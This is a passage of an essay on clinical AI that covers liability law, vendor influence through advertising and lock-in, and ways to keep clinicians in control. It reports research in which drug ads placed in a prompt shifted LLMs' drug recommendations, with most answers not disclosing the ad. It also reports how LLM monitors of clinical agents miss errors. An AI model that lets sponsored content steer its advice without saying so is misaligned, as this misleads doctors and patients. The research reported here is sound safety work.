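The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, available on Justia, shows how a contract can protect a vendor and where that protection stops. The software was simpler than today's AI, but the company's defence was much the same.

In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart tests because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic licensed a screening programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to HeartWise, whose software marked each result normal or abnormal. The software marked Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements as normal. By his mother's account, a nurse practitioner then told him he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition.

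HeartWise's representative testified that no independent doctor reviewed its reports before they went back to clinics, because the company did not practise medicine. The licence made the clinic responsible for interpreting the scan. But one of the clinic's owners, a doctor who had reviewed the report, testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died.

The court upheld the dismissal of the negligence claims Sampson's widow brought against HeartWise, partly because the licence made the clinic's doctors responsible for interpretation and diagnosis. The judges said HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's protocols, but she had not alleged a failure in either. Her own expert, a cardiologist, blamed the clinic for using a programme designed for people in their fifties on a man of 29. The decision therefore doesn't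 protect a vendor with a similar licence from a claim that its software is defective.

Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) reports that the developer, HeartWise, wasn't held liable because its licence left final decisions to doctors, which is true only of the negligence claims against it. The court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise, whose brochure had called the screening comprehensive and said it "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, on procedural grounds. All the revived claims went back to the trial court. A vendor that limits its duties in a licence can still be sued over what it told patients in its marketing.

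### How contracts move the cost

A patient who never signed the contract between a clinic and a vendor can sue the vendor regardless of the contract's terms. But the contract may determine who ultimately pays, because many such contracts include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses.

Suppose a jury awards the patient $2 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the vendor, 40% to the doctor and 20% to the clinic. Without an indemnity, the vendor owes $800,000. If the clinic has agreed to indemnify the vendor, and state law allows it, the clinic owes that $800,000 as well as its own $400,000, and the vendor pays nothing. If the doctor is an employee, the clinic or its insurer would usually cover her share too. Vendors also commonly cap what they owe customers, often at about a year's fees, so the clinic could recover little from the vendor even if the software caused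 the whole loss.

A doctor who signs up for a tool herself accepts the terms without a hospital's lawyers to negotiate them. A malpractice payment made on her behalf can also harm her later, because insurers must report it to a federal database that hospitals check before granting privileges. An opinion piece on the medical blog KevinMD (2026) argues that vendors lose clinicians' trust when their terms put all the risk of the model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. It calls for clear performance claims, a defined intended use and "real indemnification", meaning the vendor would cover some of the clinician's losses.

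Patients who use a consumer chatbot have accepted its terms themselves. The lawsuit by Scott Winters, the ChatGPT user who nearly died of blood clots, may test how far those terms protect a vendor.

### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Legal scholars expected doctors to face the greatest risk when they departed from standard care. In a JAMA analysis summarised by HealthExec, Nicholson Price and colleagues warned that doctors could be liable if they rejected AI advice that matched standard care or followed AI advice that did not.

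Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and added German participants. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital's AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the dose he chose harmed her. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The US averages in the newer experiment were:

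| AI's recommendation | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Rejecting advice to give the standard dose lowered the doctor's score by 0.71 points. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the score was about the same whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, contrary to the scholars' warning.

A doctor who rejects the standard dose gives a nonstandard one, so it also helps to compare doctors who gave the same treatment. Those who gave the nonstandard dose scored 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 against its advice. Those who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 with its support and 5.03 against its advice. With either dose, doctors scored 0.42 points higher when the AI supported their choice, a larger difference than the 0.29 points they gained by giving the standard dose.

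The 248 German physicians responded similarly, rating the doctor 6.03 for accepting standard advice and 5.31 for rejecting it. Their views matter because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave US adults a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and asked them for a verdict. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the bleed than if the radiologist had worked without AI.

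These results give a doctor who fears a lawsuit a reason to agree with the software. Agreeing made her decision look more reasonable when the AI recommended standard care, and did not clearly hurt her when it recommended nonstandard care. If the software is usually right, this pressure may help patients, since doctors in the melanoma study lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. But the pressure is just as strong when the software is wrong and the patient most needs her to disagree.

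Real trials could turn out differently. Tacconelli's participants heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the US recruits for not finishing or for failing attention checks. All four averages were above the midpoint, so participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable. The vignettes varied the doctor's decision but did not vary how carefully he checked the advice. A jury might be much harsher on a doctor who had accepted the advice without looking at the patient's file.

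In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US participants divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system in two scenarios involving generative AI. A third assigned at least some fault to the AI. When the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, participants often shifted that blame to the user and the victim. This fits Elish's account, although jurors may treat doctors differently from other users. The shift towards the victim could matter most for people who consult a chatbot alone, because in most US states an injured person who bears more than half of the fault recovers no damages.

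### Europe makes vendors easier to sue

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product, so a patient making a claim against a vendor would not have to argue that the software is a product. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

He would also not have to prove that the vendor was careless, only that the software was defective and caused his injury. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once he shows that it is likely. The vendor can't use a contract to limit what it owes him, or pay him less because the doctor also made a mistake. It can still agree with the hospital on how to share the cost.

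The claimant may still lose, because one wrong answer does not prove a defect. The software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and nobody can expect a diagnostic tool to be right every time. The vendor's labelling helps set those expectations, so the phrase "supports, does not replace" still helps the vendor somewhat. But the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a vendor can foresee that busy doctors will rely on its product.

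The directive does not change claims against doctors, which depend on national law. According to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a radiologist is generally liable only if the patient shows fault, harm and a causal link between them.

### The AMA's proposal

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework for dividing liability. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it gives physicians, developers and deploying organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the tool's development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

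Two weeks later, Bettelheim reported that the AMA had called for state and federal laws to match. It wants to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they use as intended injures a patient. Vendors would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they required the physician to use the product.

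These proposals are based on the principle that each party should be liable for what it controls. In the case of the missed clot, the vendor should pay if it hid a known flaw, and the clinic should pay if it received a warning and didn't pass it on. The doctor should pay if she saw the swollen calf and ignored it. This is fair, and it gives each of them a reason to prevent the errors they can prevent most easily.

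The AMA wants physicians to keep control and face less liability. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) quotes the AMA's Margaret Lozovatsky as saying that clinical decision-making must stay with clinicians. By the AMA's own principle, a doctor who insists on making the final decision should answer for how she makes it. The association can reply that she controls the decision but not the quality of the information she receives. In one of its examples, software bases a plausible recommendation on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete lab results, and the physician cannot verify the data behind it.

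The protection for using a product "as intended" could also protect doctors very little, because the vendor defines the intended use. If the label requires doctors to verify every output, the vendor can argue that a doctor who missed an error didn't use the product as intended. She would then lose the protection in many of the cases where she needs it. A law could avoid this by making the protection depend on whether verification was feasible with the time and information she had.

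Protecting doctors from liability also leaves patients with fewer people to sue, so the insurance requirement matters as much to patients as to doctors. Without insurance, a start-up may have no money left by the time an injured patient wins a lawsuit. Doctors might also check less carefully if they were less worried about being sued, but this effect may be small. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed the research on US malpractice in 2020 and found little evidence that a greater risk of liability improves care.

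### "We never see the patient"

Vendors can object that they control less than the AMA supposes. They do not examine the patient, choose who gets the test or decide how many patients a doctor sees in an hour. HeartWise had no say in whether the clinic enrolled a 29-year-old. If vendors had to pay for every misuse, they might raise prices or stop selling to small clinics that can't supervise the tools well.

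The objection holds for facts that only someone in the room can observe, such as the swollen calf. It doesn't apply to design flaws, which the vendor is best placed to find in testing. The vendor also has some control over local use, because it can block the software from running on patients outside the intended age range or have it show a warning when a scan is too poor to read.

Vendors that run their software on their own servers may know more about its failures than any hospital, because they can compare outputs from hundreds of clinics. But they rarely learn what happened to the patients, and privacy rules and contracts may limit what data they can keep, so they need hospitals to report outcomes to them.

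Hospitals and vendors each want the other to do more of the monitoring. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want vendors to monitor performance because hospitals have trouble finding flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Lighter requirements are reasonable for a tool that schedules appointments, but a vendor that sells diagnostic software and chooses not to find out how it performs has a weak claim that it could not have known about the errors.

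## Do the tools empower their users or extend companies' influence?

A vendor can influence a doctor's decisions even if it leaves every decision, and most of the legal risk, to her. It chooses which treatment her software lists first, what she sees while she waits for an answer, and which information from her question it stores. The software may also save her time or give her information that changes a patient's treatment.

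A tool empowers its users if it helps them do what they want to do, on terms they can understand and change. It extends a company's influence if the company, or someone who pays it, can use the tool to shape users' decisions, collect their data or raise their costs in ways they didn't agree to and can't easily stop. A tool can do both at once, and five questions help to separate the two:

| Question | Users have more control if | The company has more influence if |
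|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | The clinic or patient decides what the tool looks for | The vendor or a sponsor decides, and users don't know |
| Who sees how it works? | Users and outsiders can examine its sources, errors and funding | Only the vendor can |
| Who can change it or leave? | A clinic can adjust the tool, switch it off or take its records elsewhere | The vendor can change the terms alone, and leaving is slow or expensive |
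| Who holds the data? | Patients and clinics decide what the vendor may keep, and why | The vendor keeps the data and can find new uses for it later |
| Who gains? | Someone has measured a benefit to patients or clinicians | Revenue grows, but nobody has shown a benefit to users |

A company's profit alone is not a bad sign, since the manufacturer also profits when a hospital buys a good scanner. Penda Health's AI Consult showed signs of both empowering its users and extending a company's influence, since Penda controlled the alerts and OpenAI gained a favourable study.

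A tool can also empower one user at another's expense. Software that helps an insurer refuse claims faster gives the insurer more control and the patient less.

### Time, access and knowledge

Trials of ambient scribes provide some of the best evidence on whether AI tools save doctors time. In one, published in NEJM AI in 2025, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Doctors given the scribe from Nabla, a French company, spent about 10% less time on each note than doctors without a scribe. Microsoft's scribe made no clear difference to the time spent on notes.

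Doctors are more enthusiastic. Seven in ten see AI as a way to automate tasks that contribute to burnout, and 76% think it can help with patient care, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. But these are mostly expectations, and about 40% said they were as concerned as they were excited.

The gain in access is easier to see. OpenEvidence is free for US clinicians, while UpToDate, an established clinical reference, charges hospitals about $500 per user, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies for investors. A doctor in a two-person rural practice can therefore use the same tool as a professor at a large teaching hospital.

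OpenEvidence can also use a patient's own record if the hospital connects it. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, describes answers that draw on several years of blood pressure readings or point to clinical trials the patient might join. A doctor with 15 minutes per patient might never look for either. Michael Roebuck, who oversees clinical software at Hurley Medical Center in Flint, Michigan, has installed many tools in almost 30 years and says this one has far exceeded expectations. His praise appears in launch publicity, so it isn't representative, but Hurley serves many poor patients, and a free tool should help hospitals like it most.

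Patients gain knowledge too, and some doctors welcome it. Benton (2026) reports in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* that Jordan Dale, who is responsible for health AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, wants patients to use ChatGPT's health features as long as they show him the conversation. Dale can then see what the patient left out. Patients who connect their records can also delete a drug they no longer take or add a missing family illness, so ChatGPT works from a more accurate history.

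### An alert that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied electronic records to doctors and made its money by selling advertising to drug companies instead of selling software, according to the law firm Dorsey (2020). The records showed decision-support alerts while the doctor was deciding what to do for a patient.

In 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted asking an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. Practice Fusion had told the opioid maker that the alert would bring a good return on investment, and both companies expected it to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped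 design it. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later pleaded guilty to charges that covered these payments.

Prosecutors also alleged 13 similar arrangements with drug companies. They said that in some, the drug company chose the guidelines behind an alert, decided which patients would trigger it or wrote its text. Practice Fusion settled these claims, so no court decided whether they were true.

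A doctor who saw the pain alert was fully in the loop, since she could ignore it and use her own judgement. But she had no way of knowing that a sponsor had paid for the alert and set its objective, and more time with the patient would not have revealed this.

The settlement allowed sponsored alerts but required Practice Fusion to hire an independent organisation to review and approve each one before use. This was a sensible compromise, because a sponsor's interest can coincide with the patient's. For example, a vaccine maker might pay for a reminder that gets more elderly people vaccinated, and the reminder would still be good advice.

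### OpenEvidence and its advertisers

OpenEvidence also relies on selling advertisements to pharmaceutical companies. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?* (2026) reports that this business had passed $100 million in annualized revenue by early 2026. The company can tailor advertisements to each clinician's specialty and interests. Investors valued the company at $12 billion in January and, according to Stenlund's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (2026), at $15 billion by October.

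Sacra estimates that advertisers pay OpenEvidence $70 to $150 or more for every thousand views, compared with $5 to $15 on Facebook or Instagram. They presumably pay more because the reader may be about to write a prescription.

OpenEvidence says that advertising pays for access and doesn't affect the answers. Travis Zack, a physician at the company, said in Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers 'ChatGPT for doctors' and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025) that AI shouldn't be limited to people who can afford it. In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) promises "an impenetrable separation" between advertisements and content, and says that separate systems produce them. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told MedCity News that the advertisement fills the few seconds the doctor would spend waiting anyway and disappears when the answer arrives.

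Practice Fusion let a sponsor design the advice, whereas OpenEvidence promises that sponsors can't influence its advice. None of the evidence here contradicts that promise, but outsiders can't inspect the two systems, and in the same policy the company reserves the right to change its rules at any time "in its sole discretion".

An experiment by researchers at Harvard and Mount Sinai shows why the separation matters. They gave 12 general-purpose LLMs 33 clinical cases and asked them to choose among drugs. In some runs, they placed a clearly labelled advertisement before the case. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

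*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary of the study, reports that the effect exceeded 20 percentage points in all three of Google's models, ranged from 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's, and was not clear in Anthropic's three most advanced models. In a heart failure case, an advertisement for the drug dapagliflozin raised the share of answers recommending it from 0% to 100% in two models. Only about 30% of answers mentioned the advertisement.

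The advertisements shifted the models' choice among acceptable treatments but did not lead them to recommend unsuitable ones, so a doctor who checked the answer against a guideline would have found nothing wrong. In NBC interviews described in Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot*, most doctors said they opened OpenEvidence's sources only when an answer surprised them. An answer that favours one reasonable drug over another is unlikely to surprise them, so they would probably not check its sources.

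The experiment didn't test OpenEvidence, and if the company keeps its promise, its model never receives the advertisement. But doctors still see the advertisement seconds before they read the answer, and the experiment didn't measure how that affects them.

On 3 December 2026, OpenEvidence offered to connect its tool to the electronic records of every US health system and practice with no licence or integration fee (Hughes 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The offer includes the contract that US privacy law requires before a vendor handles patients' records. Seugling points out that the announcement includes no data on accuracy or outcomes and no explanation of who pays for the free product.

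Privacy law would generally stop OpenEvidence from using patients' records without their permission to sell advertising. But even without those records, an advertiser would value knowing that a cardiologist has just asked about heart failure drugs. Before connecting its records, a hospital could ask whether the integrated version will show advertisements and what information will determine which ones appear.

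### OpenAI's change on training data

When OpenAI introduced its health service in January 2026, it presented the separate space for health conversations as a safeguard and promised not to use conversations there to train its foundation models, the general models behind its products. Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* quotes the company as saying it planned to suggest that people who began a health conversation elsewhere move to this space.

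In July OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation. It still promised not to train on those records, or on conversations that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting" the user had chosen.

The company changed this on 19 November. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) still rules out training its foundation models on the synced records themselves, but now allows the company to use conversations that refer to those records, and content derived from them, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. Seugling reports that the setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts, and that Giles Bruce of Becker's Hospital Review described the change as a reversal of the July pledge. Business accounts and ChatGPT for Healthcare workspaces are excluded by default.

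Suppose the man with heart failure has connected his hospital records and asks ChatGPT what his latest blood test means. ChatGPT looks up the result and quotes it in the reply. Unless he has changed the setting, OpenAI may train on the conversation that repeats the result, even though it may not train on the hospital's copy.

OpenAI also narrowed its wording on advertising. In July, it ruled out targeting advertisements with connected records or with conversations that used them. In November, it ruled this out only for the synced data and did not mention the conversations. This doesn't mean that OpenAI uses those conversations for advertising, but it has dropped an explicit promise while health advertising on ChatGPT is growing. Five days after the November statement, WebMD Ignite, a health marketing business, began offering eligible US health systems advertising on ChatGPT in collaboration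 with OpenAI, according to *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026).

OpenAI says it wants to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant", which is a serious reason to train it on users' conversations. In the Oxford trial, people using LLMs often left out important details, and real conversations are probably the best material for teaching a model to ask for them. The company also says that it doesn't sell personal data and that users can turn training off at any time.

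But OpenAI could have asked each user to opt in. Some people connected their records under the July promise, and many will never open the settings page. In the notice, OpenAI says only that it "may" send them an email or notification about material changes. Users can change the setting, but the company decides what it controls and what the default is.

OpenAI is also asking users to trust it with more. Austria (2026), in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*, notes that on the day of the new notice the company extended the health service to Android phones, desktop computers and its AI agents, with reminders based on connected records. Vaidya (2026), in *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI*, reports a survey in which Americans said they were becoming more concerned about their health data.

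### Tools that are hard to leave

A hospital can reject an AI tool only if it can manage without the tool, which is difficult when the tool comes from the company that runs the hospital's records. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, launched AI Charting in February 2026, an ambient scribe that also queues orders for tests and drugs. Sacra's *EHR Vendors Control Clinical AI* argues that record vendors have a strong incentive to supply the AI themselves, to keep OpenEvidence from becoming the program doctors turn to first. Epic says clinicians use its record summaries more than 16 million times a month.

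A hospital may have good reasons to prefer the bundled tool. Staff need no extra login, no new company receives patients' data, and the hospital has only one supplier to call if something fails. Epic has also not shut out every competitor, since Microsoft's Dragon Copilot works inside its records system.

The disadvantage of bundling appears later, when the hospital wants to switch vendors. A hospital can replace a separate scribe in a few months, but replacing a record system takes years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most hospitals will sensibly keep a bundled scribe that is only slightly worse than a competitor's, so the vendor has less reason to improve it. Texas sued Epic in December 2025, alleging that the company uses its control over records to suppress competition. Epic denies the allegation.

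According to US prosecutors, Practice Fusion also made it harder for doctors to leave. To have its software certified, the company had to let doctors export summaries of all their patients. It allegedly disabled this feature after obtaining the certificate, so doctors had to ask the company for their own patients' data. Any doctor who wanted to switch software because of the alerts would have needed Practice Fusion's help.

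### Palantir and the NHS

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has a similar concern about Palantir, a US data company known for its work with armies and intelligence agencies. In March 2020 Palantir began handling pandemic data for the NHS for £1. A contract worth about £23 million followed that December. In November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir to build the Federated Data Platform, which connects information that hospitals hold in separate systems, such as waiting lists, operating schedules and bed numbers. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years, with a first break point in 2027.

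Palantir won that contract in an open competition. But a few months earlier, NHS England had paid the company about £25 million, without a competition, to keep the existing services running and move them to whichever platform won. By then the NHS depended on Palantir enough that it had to pay Palantir to be able to switch to another supplier.

NHS England says the platform has helped hospitals carry out tens of thousands of additional operations. If so, many patients have had shorter waits. But hospitals also had extra money and staff to work through pandemic backlogs, so the number of operations alone can't show how much the platform contributed.

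The contract gives the NHS more control over its data than an ordinary ChatGPT user has over theirs. NHS bodies decide what happens to the data, and Palantir may process it only on their instructions, not for its own purposes. But the NHS depends on Palantir's software. It could take its data away in 2027, but staff would have to rebuild the tools they use every day and learn to use the replacements. Outsiders found the terms hard to judge because NHS England blacked out most of the contract before publishing it.

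### Who funds and writes the evaluations?

Hospitals and patients need evidence to judge whether a tool is worth depending on, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the result. OpenAI funded and helped to report the favourable study of AI Consult, but had no part in the later, less favourable trial. The two studies measured different things, so the difference in their results doesn't show bias, but a buyer who had read only the favourable study would expect more from the tool than the later trial could confirm.

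There is little evidence about OpenEvidence relative to how widely it is used. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found eleven studies up to January 2026 and describes the evidence as heterogeneous. By then, the company was reporting that about 400,000 US physicians used the tool every day. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that one of the company's models scored 100% in September on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. However, exam questions, like vignettes, supply the relevant facts, which a hurried doctor may leave out of a query.

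The company also cites its tool's popularity as evidence. In July OpenEvidence (2026) publicised a study by Stanford and Harvard researchers in which physicians chose its tool more often than all other AI chatbots combined. Daily use, it argued, "cannot be bought, bundled, or engineered into a workflow". Doctors are unlikely to keep using a tool they find useless, but they judge it partly by the errors they notice, and in experiments they missed many. The argument will also be weaker from now on, because free integration puts the tool into the workflow. The University of Texas Medical Branch connected OpenEvidence to its records in March, and UTMB (2026) reports strong growth in users and questions since then, which may be partly due to convenience.

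Organisations that might examine OpenEvidence critically also work with it. The JAMA Network, whose journals the AMA publishes, supplies articles to the platform, and ACEP, the US emergency physicians' association, supplies its policies and clinical tools. These agreements benefit doctors, since an answer based on JAMA is better than one based on general search results. They haven't silenced the AMA, which has since called for vendors to carry more liability. Still, readers of an AMA statement about OpenEvidence should know about the connection.

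Drug companies can also influence the answers without buying advertisements, because they pay for many of the trials that OpenEvidence summarises. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* describes a keynote that an OpenEvidence adviser gave to a society of medical publication professionals. Many of them prepare drug companies' research for journals, so they have an interest in how the tool selects papers. Doctors faced the same problem when they read the journals themselves, but they could see who had funded each trial, which a short summary may leave out.

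### Who chooses the tools?

OpenEvidence gives individual doctors an unusual amount of influence over what their hospitals adopt, and those who choose it because it helps them are exercising real control. They can sign up without going through the IT department, and Nadler says the company builds for them rather than for the executives who buy hospital software. Some then press their employers to connect the tool. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature*, Nicholas Gavin of Mount Sinai said, "Clinicians, particularly our doctors, were asking for it."

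However, a doctor who signs up on her own can't see the tool's overall error rate or how advertisers use her attention. A hospital committee could ask about both, but by the time it meets, hundreds of the hospital's doctors may already rely on the tool, and refusing it would be unpopular.

Nurses more often have tools chosen for them. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024, and 60% said they did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Nurses who worry about AI were probably more likely to respond. The union wants employers to negotiate over AI before they install it. Employers might object that this would delay useful tools, but nurses often know which alarms are false and which steps a new system will add, and it is cheaper to learn this before buying the system.

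In June 2025, after the NHS had chosen Palantir as a supplier, representatives of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, voted that the company was an unacceptable partner, citing its record and the risk to patients' trust. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, told a parliamentary committee that the union had chosen "ideology over patient interest". As Mosley suggests, ending the contract would harm patients if the platform shortens waits. Keeping it would also harm them if they withhold information from their doctors because they distrust the company that processes it.

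Patients have the least say. The Light Collective, a patient-run US non-profit, wants them to help govern health AI and to share in the benefits when companies profit from their data. In England, the patient campaign Just Treatment joined doctors' and pensioners' groups in 2023 in a legal challenge to the Federated Data Platform. Lawsuits are expensive, though, and come after the main decisions have been made. A hospital could instead put patients on the committee that chooses its software, but one or two volunteers would struggle to assess a contract hundreds of pages long without independent help.

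## Which arrangements keep clinicians in control?

An arrangement gives a clinician more control over an AI tool if it raises her correction rate, the share of the AI's errors that she corrects, without making her reject more of its good advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one arrangement, a traffic light beside the AI's advice, on 72 physicians trained in AI. In an earlier trial, the same team found that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered trained physicians' diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points.

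Each physician in the new trial assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the second group 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

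That figure averages over sound and flawed advice, so it doesn't measure how often physicians corrected bad advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, physicians did about 15 points better on those. But some physicians may also have accepted good advice because the signals reassured them, which helps patients without making physicians better at catching errors. The accuracy figure and the light always appeared together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

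### How the light works and when it fails

According to the trial plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each give a confidence score for the recommendation, and the software averages the scores. One of the three, GPT-5.1, also wrote the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

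Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If the three models rate a flawed recommendation at 90%, 65% and 55%, the average is 70% and the light turns red. If two of them miss the flaw and rate the recommendation at 98% while the third rates it at 80%, the average is 92%. The light is then orange, because the two high ratings outweigh the lower one. If all three make the same mistake, they may all rate the recommendation at 100%, and the physician sees a green light for a wrong diagnosis.

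The trial probably made the light look better than it would be in practice. The researchers added the errors themselves, so even GPT-5.1 had a fair chance of detecting them. GPT-5.1 is more likely to miss a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own.

Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, put 200 radiology questions to 34 LLMs and combined some of them in groups of three. On about 6% of the questions, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer. The models' confidence was also a poor warning of dangerous errors. It averaged 88% for those errors and 95% for correct answers, measured by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly.

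Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. As models improve, a traffic-light system may therefore have fewer errors to catch but miss a larger share of them.

A checker that sees different information may help more than another model's opinion. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in the work of AI agents that order tests and drugs through a patient's record, then asked six LLMs to find them. When the LLMs saw only the agent's final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of correct cases and could not pick out errors that left the answer unchanged, such as a skipped blood test. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record data, they wrongly flagged only 7% of correct cases and caught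 most of the errors. Adding a program that checked fixed rules against the full record raised detection to 97%, though such rules are easier to write for a potassium dose than for a difficult diagnosis.

Even a good checker raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose it flags 85% of wrong actions and 7% of correct ones, roughly the rates for Ghafouri's LLMs when they had the full evidence. If 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong, it will flag eight or nine of them along with about 69 correct ones. About eight in nine warnings would then be false, and clinicians may stop reading them.

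### Who gives the first opinion?

A clinician can also protect her judgement by writing down her diagnosis before she sees the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse. They gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 customised for the task.

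In the AI-second group, physicians first answered using conventional references such as UpToDate, then pasted the case and their answers into the software. After reading its assessment, they kept or revised their answers. Physicians in the AI-first group saw the software's assessment before giving their own answers. In both groups, the software could then show where the physician's answers and the AI's differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

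| | Physicians | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional references only | 43 (the AI-second group's first answers) | 75% | – |
| AI second | 43 | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 27 | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | – | 87% | – |

The three-point difference between the two orders and the difference in time could both be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16. The trial therefore gives some evidence against the idea that committing first makes physicians more accurate.

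Physicians in the AI-second group attempted each case twice, so part of the improvement over their first answers may come from thinking again. This can't explain the AI-first group's higher score. After physicians in the AI-second group saw the AI's opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the AI left them with a worse plan in about 8% of cases.

The AI's output was also less independent when the physician went first, because its input included her answers. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases where the AI went second and 3% of cases where it went first. Her answers sometimes influenced the output even when the model was instructed to disregard them. If she had missed a blood clot, the AI's list might have omitted it too, falsely confirming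 her diagnosis.

A hospital could keep both opinions independent by having the software analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding the result until she has committed to her answer. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement. They also did not report scores separately for cases where the AI was wrong, so the trial can't show which order gives the higher correction rate.

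Hospitals still have good reasons to let the clinician make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, where time allows. She practises making the diagnosis herself, and the hospital gets a record of what she would have decided alone. With that record and the correct diagnosis, the hospital can work out how often the AI corrected her and how often it misled her. If she sees the AI's answer first, nobody can tell afterwards whether she judged it correct or merely accepted it.

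### The AI interviews the patient and a physician approves the plan

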